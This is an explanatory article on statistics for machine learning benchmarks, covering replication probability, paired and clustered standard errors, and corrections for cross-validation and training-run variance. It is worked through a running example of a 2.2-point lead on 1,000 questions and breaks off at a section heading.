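# Replication probability and borderline p-values in machine learning: judging whether a small benchmark lead would hold up if the experiment were repeated

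## P-values, power and what it means to repeat a result

Replication probability is the chance that an experiment which gave a statistically significant result would give one again, in the same direction, if someone repeated it on new data. The question comes up in machine learning when one model scores slightly higher than another on a benchmark (a set of test questions or tasks with known answers). Researchers often run a significance test on the gap, which yields a p-value. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant, and a result with a p-value between roughly 0.01 and 0.05 is borderline.

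A p-value does not directly give the chance that a repeat will succeed. Goodman (1992) pointed out that this chance can be much lower than people expect. Berrar (2024), in *Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments*, derived formulas for comparisons common in machine learning and concluded that a p-value just under 0.05 is hardly more informative about a repeat than a coin flip. This matters in practice because, as Berrar notes, a new method usually has to clearly outperform established ones to get into a top venue, and some venues ask reviewers whether the paper includes a significance test.

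### A 2.2-point lead on 1,000 questions

Suppose two models, A and B, answer the same 1,000 questions. On 882 of them, both models are right or both are wrong. A alone is right on 70 and B alone on 48, so A's observed margin is 22 questions, or 2.2 percentage points. The true margin, which we can't observe, is the difference we would find if we tested both models on unlimited questions from the same source.

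The null hypothesis says that the true margin is zero. If so, each of the 118 questions that separate the models is like the toss of a fair coin, as likely to fall to B as to A. In 118 fair tosses, the gap between heads and tails typically strays from zero by about √118, or 10.9. This typical stray is the standard error, and on a 1,000-question test it amounts to 1.09 points. Dividing the observed difference by the standard error gives the z-score:

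z = (70 − 48) / √118 = 2.03

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no true difference. For a z-score of 2.03 it is 0.043. This p-value is two-sided, so it counts leads of this size for B as well as for A. A z-score of 1.96 corresponds to p = 0.05, the usual significance threshold, so A's lead is barely significant. If one of A's 70 questions had gone to B instead, the split would have been 69 to 49 and the p-value 0.066.

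The calculation assumes that the models are equally good, so its output cannot be the probability that they are. The p-value also depends on the experimenter's plans. As Berrar stresses, it takes into account results that could have occurred but did not, and a different stopping rule changes which results those are. A researcher who planned to stop after 500 questions if A was already significantly ahead, and otherwise to continue to 1,000, would need a different p-value for the same 70 and 48.

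### Power

Power is the probability that an experiment gives a significant result, for a given true margin and sample size. Suppose the models keep differing on about 118 questions in every 1,000, so that the standard error stays at 1.09 points. If A's true margin is 1 point, a test with 1,000 questions comes out significant about 15% of the time. This rises to 79% at 3 points and 96% at 4 points. If the true margin is zero, 5% of such tests still come out significant, half in favour of A and half in favour of B.

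Papers that report a p-value often leave out power, partly for historical reasons. Ronald Fisher, who popularized the p-value in the 1920s, treated it as a measure of evidence against the null hypothesis. He didn't specify an alternative hypothesis, which is needed to compute power. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a rule for making decisions, and theirs required the experimenter to name an alternative hypothesis, fix a threshold beforehand and weigh the risk of a false alarm against the risk of missing a real difference. Power is one minus the risk of a miss. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, describe today's practice as a blend of the two approaches. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2018), in *Statistical Rituals*, argues that psychology textbook writers kept the 5% threshold but dropped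 the concern with power, leaving a routine that neither Fisher nor Neyman and Pearson would have approved.

Berrar points out that an exact repeat has the same power, and so the same chance of success, as the original experiment, because the sample size, threshold and true margin are the same. The original's p-value of 0.043 does not change that chance. It only gives some evidence about the true margin, and therefore about how likely the repeat is to succeed.

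### What counts as a repeat

Repeating a result can mean different things. If someone reruns the same two models on the same 1,000 questions with the same random seeds, A alone should again be right on 70 questions and B alone on 48, with a p-value of 0.043, give or take small numerical differences between machines. This is a useful check on the code and the bookkeeping, but it provides no evidence on whether A would lead on other questions.

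In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) reviewed 101 papers and found authors using the same terms in incompatible ways. In their scheme, which builds on definitions from the Association for Computing Machinery, a result is repeatable if the original team gets it again from its own code and data, and reproducible if a different team gets it with that same code and data. It is replicable if a different team gets the same or congruent results using different code, different data or both. Only about 16% of the papers dealt mainly with replicability, which Raff and colleagues consider highly understudied.

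Berrar's definition is narrower, and replication probability requires it. The repeat keeps the same learning algorithms, training and test set sizes, performance metric, statistical test and implementation. A different investigator may carry it out, and the data are a new random sample from the same population. For models A and B, that means 1,000 new questions from the same source as the first 1,000. A researcher might also want to redraw other things, such as the training runs that produced the models, and that choice affects which p-value to compute.

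Once the new data are in, there is still the matter of what "it replicated" means. People use the phrase in at least three senses:

- the result is significant again, in the same direction;
- the difference has the same sign, so A is ahead again by any amount;
- the difference is of similar size.

These criteria can easily give different answers. Suppose only A is right on 62 of the new questions and only B is right on 51. A leads again, so the sign has held. The lead is 1.1 points with a p-value of 0.30, so it is no longer significant. Whether the size has held depends on the standard used. The new lead is half the old one, but each lead has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so a difference of this size between two runs is unremarkable.

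A field's replication rate can depend heavily on how success is judged. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, applied thirteen methods of judging success and got replication rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%. By the most common criterion, significance with the same pattern as the original, 49% of 164 papers replicated, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*. The effects in the repeats were less than half the size of the originals (correlations of 0.10 against 0.25). Some decline was to be expected because the teams repeated only positive results.

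From here on, a replication is successful if it is significant at 0.05 in the same direction as the original, on new data and at the same sample size. Berrar uses the same criterion, which lets us compute the probability of replication before running anything. The standard is demanding for a borderline result. If the models again differ on 118 questions, A must again lead by at least 22, its full original lead. Requiring only that the same model lead again would be far too lax, because two equally good models would pass that test nearly half the time. Some statisticians object to using significance to judge a repeat at all, which affects how to interpret a low replication probability.

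### Reading p = 0.01 as a 99% chance

Subtracting the p-value from 1 does not give the chance that a repeat will succeed, though many researchers treat it that way. They would give a result with p = 0.01 a 99% chance of being significant again, and model A's lead, with p = 0.043, a chance of about 96%. According to the power figures above, A's chance would be that high only if the true margin were 4 points, nearly twice what the experiment found. With a true margin of 1 point the chance is 15%, and with no true margin it is 2.5%, because a significant lead for B does not count as a replication. All of these true margins are possible after a p-value of 0.043. Gigerenzer gives the example of a die that shows a six on two throws in a row. If the die is fair, the p-value is 1/36, or about 0.03, but nobody would expect a double six on 97% of later attempts.

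Researchers still commonly mistake 1 − p for the probability that a repeated experiment would give a significant result. Gigerenzer describes a survey that Michael Oakes published in 1986 of 70 British academic psychologists, all with at least two years of research experience. Oakes gave them a result with p = 0.01 and asked whether it followed that 99% of a large number of repeats would be significant. Sixty percent said it did.

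Later surveys found the same mistake at varying rates. Gigerenzer pooled them and found it among 20% of psychologists who taught statistics or methodology (23 of 115), 39% of other academic psychologists (282 of 724) and 66% of students (659 of 991). The student figure is weak evidence about p-values, because 947 of the 991 students answered a question about confidence intervals instead. So did 118 of those 724 academics, and excluding them lowers the 39% to about 35%. Response rates were also low where reported, at 10% in a large Spanish survey and 7% in one covering Italy and Chile. Gigerenzer suspects that people with better statistical training were more likely to reply, in which case the true rates are higher.

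Researchers outside psychology make the same mistake. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond psychology*, recruited 1,479 researchers and students in China from many fields and showed 759 of them a result with p = 0.008. Of these, 55% accepted that a repeat would be significant 99% of the time. The rate was 54% in engineering and agronomy and 48% among people with degrees in mathematics or statistics. It was lowest among psychologists, at 42%. The participants volunteered through online advertisements, and nearly two thirds of those who began the survey dropped out, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

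Some of the error measured in surveys of this type is probably guessing. *Hypothesis Testing and Confidence Interval Misinterpretations among Psychology Researchers and Students*, a review of 32 studies, reports that in Oakes's survey and several modelled on it, every statement was false and respondents could only tick "true" or "false", with no "don't know" option. In a related survey on confidence intervals that let people skip statements, between 20% and 60% of master's students skipped, depending on the statement.

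However, a study with a different design supports the same conclusion. Lai, Fidler and Cumming (2012), in *Subjective p Intervals*, asked researchers who had published in leading psychology, medicine and statistics journals to imagine an experiment with p = 0.02 and to give a range with an 80% chance of containing the p-value of a repeat. Under conservative assumptions, the correct range is 0.0003 to 0.30. The 360 people who replied gave ranges with only a 40% to 50% chance of containing the repeat's p-value, so they expected p-values to vary much less than they do. The response rate was again 7%, but guessing at true-or-false items cannot explain the result.

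The most recent review, by Lytsy and colleagues, covers 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and reports that the studies frequently found the replication fallacy. They did not pool the results because the studies' questions and participants differed so much, and they found that several surveys had marked wrong answers as correct. None of this evidence measures how machine learning researchers in particular interpret p-values. Berrar says only that it is "tempting to speculate" that the misconception is about as common in other disciplines.

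Berrar poses a multiple-choice question to machine learning readers. Researchers compare two classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) on 44 datasets from a public repository and find that classifier A does significantly better than classifier B, with p = 0.01. What is the probability that A will again significantly outperform B in an exact replication? The options are about 0.50, about 0.99, about 0.75, at least 0.90, at most 0.10, and that the p-value is uninformative.

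Under Berrar's formulas for comparisons of this type, the probability of replication is about 0.75 for a result that most people would call highly significant, so an estimate of 0.90 or more is too optimistic. The p-value does carry information about replication, because a small p-value makes a sizeable true margin more plausible, and the true margin determines how often a repeat succeeds. But this information is indirect and depends on assumptions about how large the true margin is.

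## Computing a p-value that matches the repeat you have in mind

Model A's p-value of 0.043 applies to a repeat in which the same two models answer 1,000 new questions from the same source. If the repeat would also retrain the models or use other datasets, the margin would vary more between experiments and the right p-value would be larger. Any estimate of replication probability starts from a p-value, so it can be reliable only if that p-value accounts for everything the repeat would change.

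### What the repeat draws afresh

The repeat that changes least keeps the same models and questions and only collects new answers. Language models normally pick each word at random from a weighted list of candidates, so a model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, notes that a model's score can vary between runs by more than the reported gap between two models. Setting the temperature (the parameter that controls this randomness) to zero does not fully remove the variation. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, explain that rounding errors can change a model's response depending on the hardware, the software and the batch in which a request runs.

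A repeat on new questions brings new answers too. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two contributions:

variance of a score = variance from the choice of questions + variance from the sampling of answers

When each model answers each question once, the usual standard error already includes the variation from sampling both questions and answers, because every new question comes with a new answer. The standard error of 1.09 points for models A and B therefore needs no extra allowance for answer sampling.

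Running the same benchmark several times and measuring the spread of the total scores captures only answer sampling, not the variation that comes from the choice of questions. Wang criticizes the developers of Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for basing their confidence intervals on this kind of rerun. If two models always give the same answers, and A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right while B gets 52, rerunning them changes nothing, but on 100 new questions each score would typically move by about 5 points.

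Suppose that half of the variance in A's lead in the running example comes from answer sampling. Counting only that half gives a standard error of 0.77 points and a p-value of 0.004. That is a fair test of whether A beats B on these 1,000 questions, but it ignores the luck involved in choosing them. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call accuracy on a fixed set of questions benchmark accuracy, and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions generalized accuracy. NIST's overview, *New Report*, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Replication on new questions concerns generalized accuracy.

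If each model answers each question several times, the answers to each question should be averaged into a single score before the standard error is computed. Treating five answers to each of 1,000 questions as 5,000 independent results makes the standard error too small. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance of a score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the variation between questions remains.

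Training also adds variation, because the same method trained from two different random starting points gives somewhat different models. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) modelled the whole benchmarking process and found that data sampling, random initialization and the choice of hyperparameters (settings fixed before training) all affect results markedly. They also found that varying more of these sources brings an imperfect estimate of performance closer to the ideal one, with 51 times less computation than the ideal procedure.

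The standard error to use depends on what the repeat would draw:

| The repeat draws new | Standard error of the margin |
|---|---|
| answers to the same questions | the part due to answer sampling alone |
| questions | standard deviation of the per-question differences ÷ √(number of questions) |
| groups of related questions | the clustered standard error |
| datasets | standard deviation of the per-dataset margins ÷ √(number of datasets) |
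| training and test data, estimated by cross-validation | the variance-corrected standard error |
| training runs and questions | √(squared standard error from questions + variance between runs ÷ number of runs) |

### Two models on the same questions

Models A and B answered the same questions, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. A benchmark that happens to contain many easy questions raises both scores and leaves the gap roughly unchanged. A paired test uses the per-question differences, where this shared variation cancels out. The p-value of 0.043 comes from McNemar's test, a paired test for right-or-wrong answers that uses only the 118 questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

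Treating the two scores as independent adds the shared luck back into the variance of their difference. Suppose that A scored 80.0% and B 77.8%. The formula for independent scores takes the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. This gives a standard error of 1.82 points for the difference, a z-score of 1.21 and a p-value of 0.23, so a researcher using it would not find a significant difference. The formula is right if the models answered separate random samples of questions, but here they answered the same questions, so it gives the wrong variance.

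The size of the mistake depends on how often the models disagree. Kübler and colleagues estimate that it inflates the standard error about 2.2 times when both models score around 50% and disagree on about 10% of questions, which is typical when one model is a compressed version of the other. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports that, across 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, the independent formula needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one to detect the same gap. In Wang's example from HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems, two models scoring around 50% would need a gap of about 11 points to reach p < 0.05 on an unpaired test and about 8 points on a paired one. Pairing and averaging over many answers would together reduce this to between 2 and 4 points.

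A paired test needs the results for each question, but many papers publish only total scores. Wang's rule of thumb for those papers, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models, is that on many benchmarks the standard error of the paired difference is close to the standard error of one model's score. Model A's standard error is 1.26 points, which would give a p-value of 0.08. The rule is cruder than the paired test but much better than assuming the two models' scores are independent.

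McNemar's test also has an exact version, which uses the probabilities of fair coin tosses instead of the normal curve. For a split of 70 to 48 it gives p = 0.053, so A's lead is significant by one version of the test and not by the other. Kotawala found the same disagreement in a real leaderboard comparison. Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B differ by 0.46 points on HellaSwag, a benchmark of 10,042 questions about how everyday situations continue, with p = 0.049 by the approximate test and 0.054 by the exact one.

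The exact test is not always the better choice. Because the number of questions won is a whole number, no test on 118 questions can have a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%. If the models are equally good, a split of 70 to 48 or wider occurs 5.3% of the time, and a split of 71 to 47 or wider occurs 3.4% of the time. Both splits are significant at the 5% level under the approximate test, but only the second is under the exact test. The mid-p test, a common compromise, counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.043 here, the same as the approximate test. So 0.043 is a reasonable p-value to use, as long as nobody chooses the test after seeing which ones give a result below 0.05.

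### When the benchmark is small

The choice of version matters more on small benchmarks, because the normal approximation relies on large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tens of thousands of small benchmarks with known true accuracies and checked how often 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation.) For a single model on 100 questions, the usual interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, also did badly.

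For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which is built for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. When they compared two models on the same questions, only the Bayesian intervals were reliable with few questions. They accept that normal approximations work well with thousands of questions, but they don't name a cut-off because the number needed depends on the situation.

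In a paired comparison, the number of questions that only one model gets right matters more than the total. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, of which A alone gets 9 right and B alone gets 2. The approximate test gives p = 0.035 for A's 7-point lead, and the exact test gives 0.065. With only 11 such questions, the exact test or a Bayesian interval is safer. Benchmarks of this size are common among the harder tests of language models. AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, has 15 problems per paper, and MLE-bench, which tests machine learning engineering, has 75 competitions.

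### Related questions

The calculation so far treats each question as a separate draw. But many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, or translate one question into many languages. If model A happens to handle a passage well, it is likely to gain on several questions at once, so 1,000 such questions contain less information than 1,000 unrelated ones.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors for these benchmarks. To compare two models, you subtract the average difference from each question's difference and add up these deviations within each passage. You then square the passage totals, sum the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of questions. If the deviations within a passage are unrelated, they tend to cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they are positively correlated, the passage totals are larger and so is the standard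 error.

Adjusting for clustering can greatly increase the standard error. Miller calculated the standard error of a single score with and without the adjustment, using Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the adjustment raised it from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On the reading test RACE-H, it rose by only 10%.

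Even a weak correlation between questions from the same passage would make model A's lead non-significant at the 0.05 level. Suppose the 1,000 questions came from 200 passages, with five questions each, and the score differences between the models had a correlation of 0.1 within a passage. The variance would grow by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4, raising the standard error from 1.09 to 1.29 points and the p-value from 0.043 to 0.09.

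How to group the questions depends on what would change in the repeat. Kotawala took the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a test covering 14 subjects, and checked whether the benchmark had enough questions to detect each of the nine gaps between neighbouring models with 80% power, a stricter criterion than significance. It had too few for four of the gaps, and for six once the questions were grouped by subject. Grouping by subject is right if a repeat would use other subjects. If it would use new questions from the same 14 subjects, grouping by subject overstates the uncertainty, and the relevant groups are smaller, such as questions that share a source text. Having only 14 groups is also a problem, because Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors, like ordinary ones, give intervals that are too narrow when there is little data.

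### Many datasets

Researchers often compare two learning algorithms on a collection of datasets (Berrar's example uses 44) and want to know whether the winner would win again on a similar collection. The unit of analysis is then the dataset. Adding questions to a dataset makes the margin on that dataset more precise, but if each algorithm wins on some kinds of data, only adding datasets can establish how often each one wins.

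The usual choice here is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Suppose A's margins over B on ten datasets, in points, are 0.2, −0.3, 0.4, −0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5, 2.0 and 9.0. The test ranks them by size, ignoring the sign, so 0.2 gets rank 1 and 9.0 gets rank 10. It then adds the ranks of the datasets where B won, 2 and 4, to get 6. If the algorithms were equally good, each margin would be as likely to be negative as positive, and 14 of the 1,024 possible patterns of signs would give B a total of 6 or less. Doubling for the two-sided test gives p = 0.027.

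An ordinary paired t-test, which divides the average margin by its standard error, gives p = 0.12 on the same numbers. The 9-point margin raises the average but raises the estimated spread even more, so A's largest win makes the result less significant. Using ranks limits the influence of a single unusual dataset. It also avoids some of the problems with comparing margins across datasets, since 2 points can be trivial on a noisy task and large on one where both algorithms are close to 100%. The sign test goes further and counts only wins, 8 out of 10 here. It ignores how small B's wins were and gives p = 0.11.

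The signed-rank test assumes that the margins scatter roughly symmetrically around their centre and that the datasets are independent, so ten variants of one dataset do not count as ten datasets. If the margins all come from a single pair of trained language models, a lucky training run can raise A's scores on every dataset, which no test across datasets can detect.

### Cross-validation

With a small dataset, researchers often train and test repeatedly on different parts of it. In ten-fold cross-validation, they split the data into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, repeating until every part has been the test set. Doing this with two algorithms gives ten margins between them, but running a paired t-test on those margins can be misleading.

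The t-test requires independent margins, but the ten margins here are not independent. Any two of the ten training sets share eight ninths of their examples, so a quirk of the dataset that favours A affects most or all of the results. The margins therefore vary less than margins from ten experiments on fresh data would, and the test overstates the precision of their mean.

Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, derived a correction for repeated random splits of a dataset. If s² is the sample variance of the margins, J the number of splits, n₁ the number of training examples and n₂ the number of test examples, the two versions of the squared standard error are:

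ordinary: s² × 1/J

corrected: s² × (1/J + n₂/n₁)

With ten splits and nine times as much training as test data, the bracket is 1/10 + 1/9 = 0.21 instead of 0.10, so the standard error grows by a factor of 1.45. An ordinary t-statistic of 2.6, with p = 0.03, shrinks to 1.8, with p = 0.11. The gap widens with more splits, and at 100 splits the ordinary standard error is 3.5 times too small by this formula. As a researcher keeps reshuffling the same data to add splits, the ordinary standard error falls towards zero, while the corrected one levels off at a third of s.

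To test the correction, Nadeau and Bengio drew 500 samples of 300 examples from a set of 20,000 images of letters and compared a classification tree with a nearest-neighbour classifier. At a 10% threshold, the ordinary t-test on repeated splits had a false positive rate they call "ridiculously high". The corrected test's rate stayed close to 10%, and using more than 15 splits added little to its power.

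Changing to a rank-based test does not fix the problem, because the dependence is in the data. Bouckaert (2004), in *Estimating Replicability of Classifier Learning Experiments*, applied the Wilcoxon test to cross-validation results from algorithms that were equally good. The test found a difference 11% of the time after a single cross-validation, 55% of the time with all the results of a repeated one, and 60% of the time with the average of each repetition. Bouckaert's remedy, which sorts the results within each repetition before averaging, lowered the rate to between 4% and 5%. Bouckaert uses "replicability" to mean the chance that the same experiment on the same dataset, with a different random split, reaches the same verdict, which is narrower than a repeat on new data.

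Nadeau and Bengio's correction is an approximation that substitutes the ratio n₂/(n₁ + n₂) for a correlation that is hard to estimate. In *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no formula can estimate the variance of a cross-validated average without bias for all kinds of data. That variance depends on how strongly the results from overlapping training sets are correlated, but one dataset provides only one cross-validated average, and reshuffling the data does not produce an independent one to compare it with. In their simulations, ignoring the correlation could produce an error as large as the variance itself. A corrected p-value of 0.04 from cross-validation is therefore less reliable than a 0.04 from a separate test set, although the ordinary t-test is clearly worse.

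### Adding the variation between training runs

In the running example, the standard error of 1.09 points measures how much the margin would vary if the same two models were tested on new questions. That is enough for a company choosing between them, since it will deploy one of these finished models. A paper that credits A's lead to a better training method makes a broader claim. Repeating its experiment would mean training both models again, and the true margin between them would vary somewhat each time.

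Suppose that the true margin varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. The two sources of variation are separate, so their variances add:

standard error = √(1.09² + 1.0²) = 1.48 points

The z-score falls from 2.03 to 2.2/1.48 = 1.49, and the p-value rises from 0.043 to 0.14. The original result was significant only for these two trained models, and it is weak evidence of a difference between the training methods. A replication probability computed from 0.043 would not apply to a repeat with one new training run of each method. That repeat would also need a lead of about 2.9 points, instead of 2.1, to be significant.

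More questions would barely reduce the standard error. With 10,000 questions, the contribution from the questions would fall to 0.34 points, but the contribution from training, which only more training runs can reduce, would remain at 1.0, and the standard error would still be 1.06.

The standard error of 1.0 point cannot be estimated from one trained model per method. Training each method five times lets a researcher measure the spread of the five margins. If all the runs use the same 1,000 questions, this spread reflects training and answer sampling but not the choice of questions, so it is not the full standard error. With only five runs, the threshold of 1.96 is also too lenient for a test based on their spread. The t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in an estimated spread, gives a threshold of 2.78 with five margins and 4.30 with three.

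### Signs that a source of variation is missing

Readers of a paper can often tell that its p-value is too small from the description of the experiment:

- The test has more observations than the researchers drew independently, for instance 5,000 answers to 1,000 questions or 100 folds from one dataset.
- The standard error would keep shrinking if the researchers reran or reshuffled the experiment, with no new questions, data or training runs.
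- The conclusion is about a method, but each method has only one trained model.
- The error bars come from reruns on fixed questions. A plot of two models' scores during training has the same limitation, as Wang points out, because every point on it comes from the same questions. Two well-separated curves can still reflect a lucky set of questions.

Researchers who can retrain a model can run a more direct check by training one method many times with different random seeds, testing the resulting models against each other in pairs, and counting the significant differences. If the test accounts for everything that varies, about 5% of the pairs should differ at the 0.05 threshold. Wang found more significant differences than expected on the question-answering benchmark Natural Questions and fewer on HellaSwag. An excess is possible because a training seed can shift a model's performance on many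 questions at once, whereas the usual standard error is calculated as if each question varied independently. Whether a question-level p-value is good enough for a claim about training methods therefore depends on the benchmark.

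## From the p-value to a replication probability

The chance that a repeat succeeds depends partly on the true margin, which a researcher who has run one experiment can only estimate. The simplest approach is to assume that this estimate is exactly right, calculate the chance, and then relax the assumption.

### If the observed margin were exact

If we measure margins in standard errors (one standard error is 1.09 points in the running example), the same calculation works for every experiment. Suppose the true margin is θ standard errors. Each time someone tests both models on 1,000 new questions, the z-score is θ plus random error that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, provided the standard error stays the same.

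The repeat succeeds if its z-score is above 1.96. The probability of that is the power:

power = Φ(θ − 1.96)

Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal curve falls below x, so Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1.96) = 0.975. If A's true margin is 3 points, θ is 2.76 and the power is Φ(0.80), or 79%, as in the earlier power figures.

The plug-in estimate puts the observed z-score in place of θ:

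plug-in estimate = Φ(z − 1.96)

For A's lead, with its z-score of 2.03, this is Φ(0.07), or 0.53. If the p-value had been exactly 0.05, the z-score would have been 1.96 and the estimate Φ(0), or exactly one half. Z-scores from repeated experiments would be distributed symmetrically around 1.96, which is also the threshold for significance, so half of them would fall below it.

Sample size does not appear in the formula. Larger experiments are more repeatable for a given true margin, but a large experiment that only just reaches p = 0.05 has found a small margin. If two models differ on 11.8% of questions, as A and B do, a p-value of 0.05 requires a lead of 4.8 points on 200 questions but only 0.7 points on 10,000. In both cases the repeat has to match the original lead to reach p = 0.05 again, and if that lead is the true margin, it will do so half the time.

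### Allowing for error in the observed margin

The original experiment involved luck too, so 2.2 points could easily be wrong by a point in either direction. The two z-scores are:

original z = θ + luck in the original

repeat z = θ + luck in the repeat

Subtracting one from the other removes θ. The gap between the two z-scores is the difference between two independent pieces of luck, each with a variance of 1. Variances add, so the gap has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. If every true margin was equally plausible before the experiment, the repeat's z-score follows a normal curve around the observed z with this larger spread, and the chance that it clears the bar is:

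predictive estimate = Φ((z − 1.96)/√2)

For A's lead this gives Φ(0.046), or 0.52. In points, the repeat's lead centres on 2.2 with a standard deviation of 1.54.

Senn (2002), in *A comment on replication, p-values and evidence*, derives this formula by Bayesian reasoning. The derivation starts from a uniform prior, which treats all true effects as equally plausible, and adds the variance of the new experiment to the uncertainty about the true effect. Cumming (2008), in *Replication and p Intervals*, reaches the same formula from the differences between successive results, as above, without stating a prior. Cumming acknowledges that a Bayesian analysis expressing ignorance about the effect would also produce it. The second derivation still assumes a uniform prior in substance, because anyone who knew that true margins in the field were usually tiny would not centre the forecast on the observed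 margin.

The predictive estimate is also the average power over the plausible true margins. If A's true margin is one standard error below the observed lead, at 1.1 points, the power is 17%. If it is one standard error above, at 3.3 points, the power is 86%. The average of the two is 52%, so the errors nearly cancel for a borderline result. They don't cancel when the p-value is very small. At p = 0.001, the plug-in estimate is 91%. A true margin one standard error higher raises the power only to 99%, while one standard error lower reduces it to 63%.

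| p-value | z-score | Plug-in estimate | Predictive estimate | Same model leads again, by any amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.64 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| 0.05 | 1.96 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 0.043 (A over B) | 2.03 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 2.58 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 0.005 | 2.81 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 3.29 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

The last column uses the predictive approach with a bar of zero instead of 1.96.

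A replication probability of 0.95 requires a p-value of about 0.0003 under the plug-in formula and about 0.00002 under the predictive one. On the 1,000-question benchmark, A would need to lead by about 3.9 points under the first formula and 4.7 under the second. Cumming contrasts figures of this kind with Ronald Fisher's standard, under which a phenomenon is established when researchers know how to run an experiment that "will rarely fail" to give a significant result. Very few single p-values in the range researchers usually celebrate come near that standard.

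The predictive formula extends to a repeat of a different size. If r is the repeat's standard error divided by the original's, the chance of success is Φ((z − 1.96r)/√(1 + r²)), and r = 1 gives the formula above. As the repeat grows without limit, r approaches zero and the chance rises to Φ(z), which equals 1 minus half the p-value, or 0.98 for A's lead. So the common reading of a p-value of 0.043 as a 96% chance of replication is roughly right only if the repeat is extremely large and all true margins were equally plausible before the original experiment.

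### Goodman's argument

Goodman published these two kinds of estimate in 1992, for p-values from 0.10 to 0.001. Bayesian statisticians had already argued that p-values overstate the evidence against the null hypothesis, and Goodman used the replication probability to make the same case to researchers who don't use Bayesian methods. Senn accepts the calculation, apart from slight numerical details, but rejects Goodman's conclusion about evidence.

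Senn also states the result more generally. Whatever p-value the first experiment gives, a second experiment of the same size has a 50% chance of giving one at least as small, in the same direction. A result with p = 0.001 therefore has a 50% chance of reaching 0.001 again. Its replication probability in the table is higher than a borderline result's only because the repeat has to reach 0.05 rather than 0.001.

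The formulas need the exact p-value. If a paper reports only that p < 0.05, the chance of a significant repeat is higher than if it reports p = 0.05, other things being equal, because the significant results include many with much smaller p-values. Senn gives the example of men selected for having a diastolic blood pressure above 100, who will, on average, have a higher reading the next time than men whose first reading was exactly 100. A table in a machine learning paper that only marks significant wins with an asterisk therefore leaves out the exact p-value, the number that matters most for predicting a repeat.

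### The chance that the same model leads again

The 0.92 in the table's last column is much more reassuring than 0.52. The psychologist Peter Killeen proposed this quantity in 2005 under the name p-rep (also written prep), as an alternative to the p-value. It is the probability that a repeat finds an effect with the same sign, of any size:

p-rep = Φ(z/√2)

The journal *Psychological Science* endorsed p-rep and recommended it over traditional methods. It was appealing because it gives a probability about the next experiment. But z comes directly from the p-value, so p-rep is the p-value on another scale and adds no information about the data. It also counts any effect in the same direction as a replication, however small, and a reader who sees 0.92 can easily mistake it for the chance of another significant result.

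Critics of p-rep focused on its assumption that all effect sizes are equally likely beforehand. *A model-averaging approach to replication* (2010) identifies this assumption as the reason p-rep tends to overestimate the chance that a repeated experiment will find an effect of the same sign. In *prep Misestimates the Probability of Replication*, Iverson, Lee and Wagenmakers (2009) found that p-rep's predictions would differ greatly from the true probabilities over any plausible series of experiments, especially when effects were small.

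Suppose a laboratory compares pairs of models that are equally good. When a comparison gives p = 0.05 by chance, p-rep is 0.92, but a repeat will favour the same model only half the time. If the true margin is half a standard error, the correct probability is 0.69. No formula based on the p-value alone can distinguish these cases from a comparison with a large true margin. Killeen and Bruno Lecoutre later defended a version of p-rep that predicts the sign of the effect in a different but related experiment. *The random effects prep continues to mispredict the probability of replication* (2010) replied that their results were incorrect, and limited even after correction.

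The predictive estimate depends on the same assumption as p-rep, so the objection applies to it too. The usual size of true effects varies between fields, and accounting for this generally lowers the estimate for a borderline result.

### How much the repeat's p-value can vary

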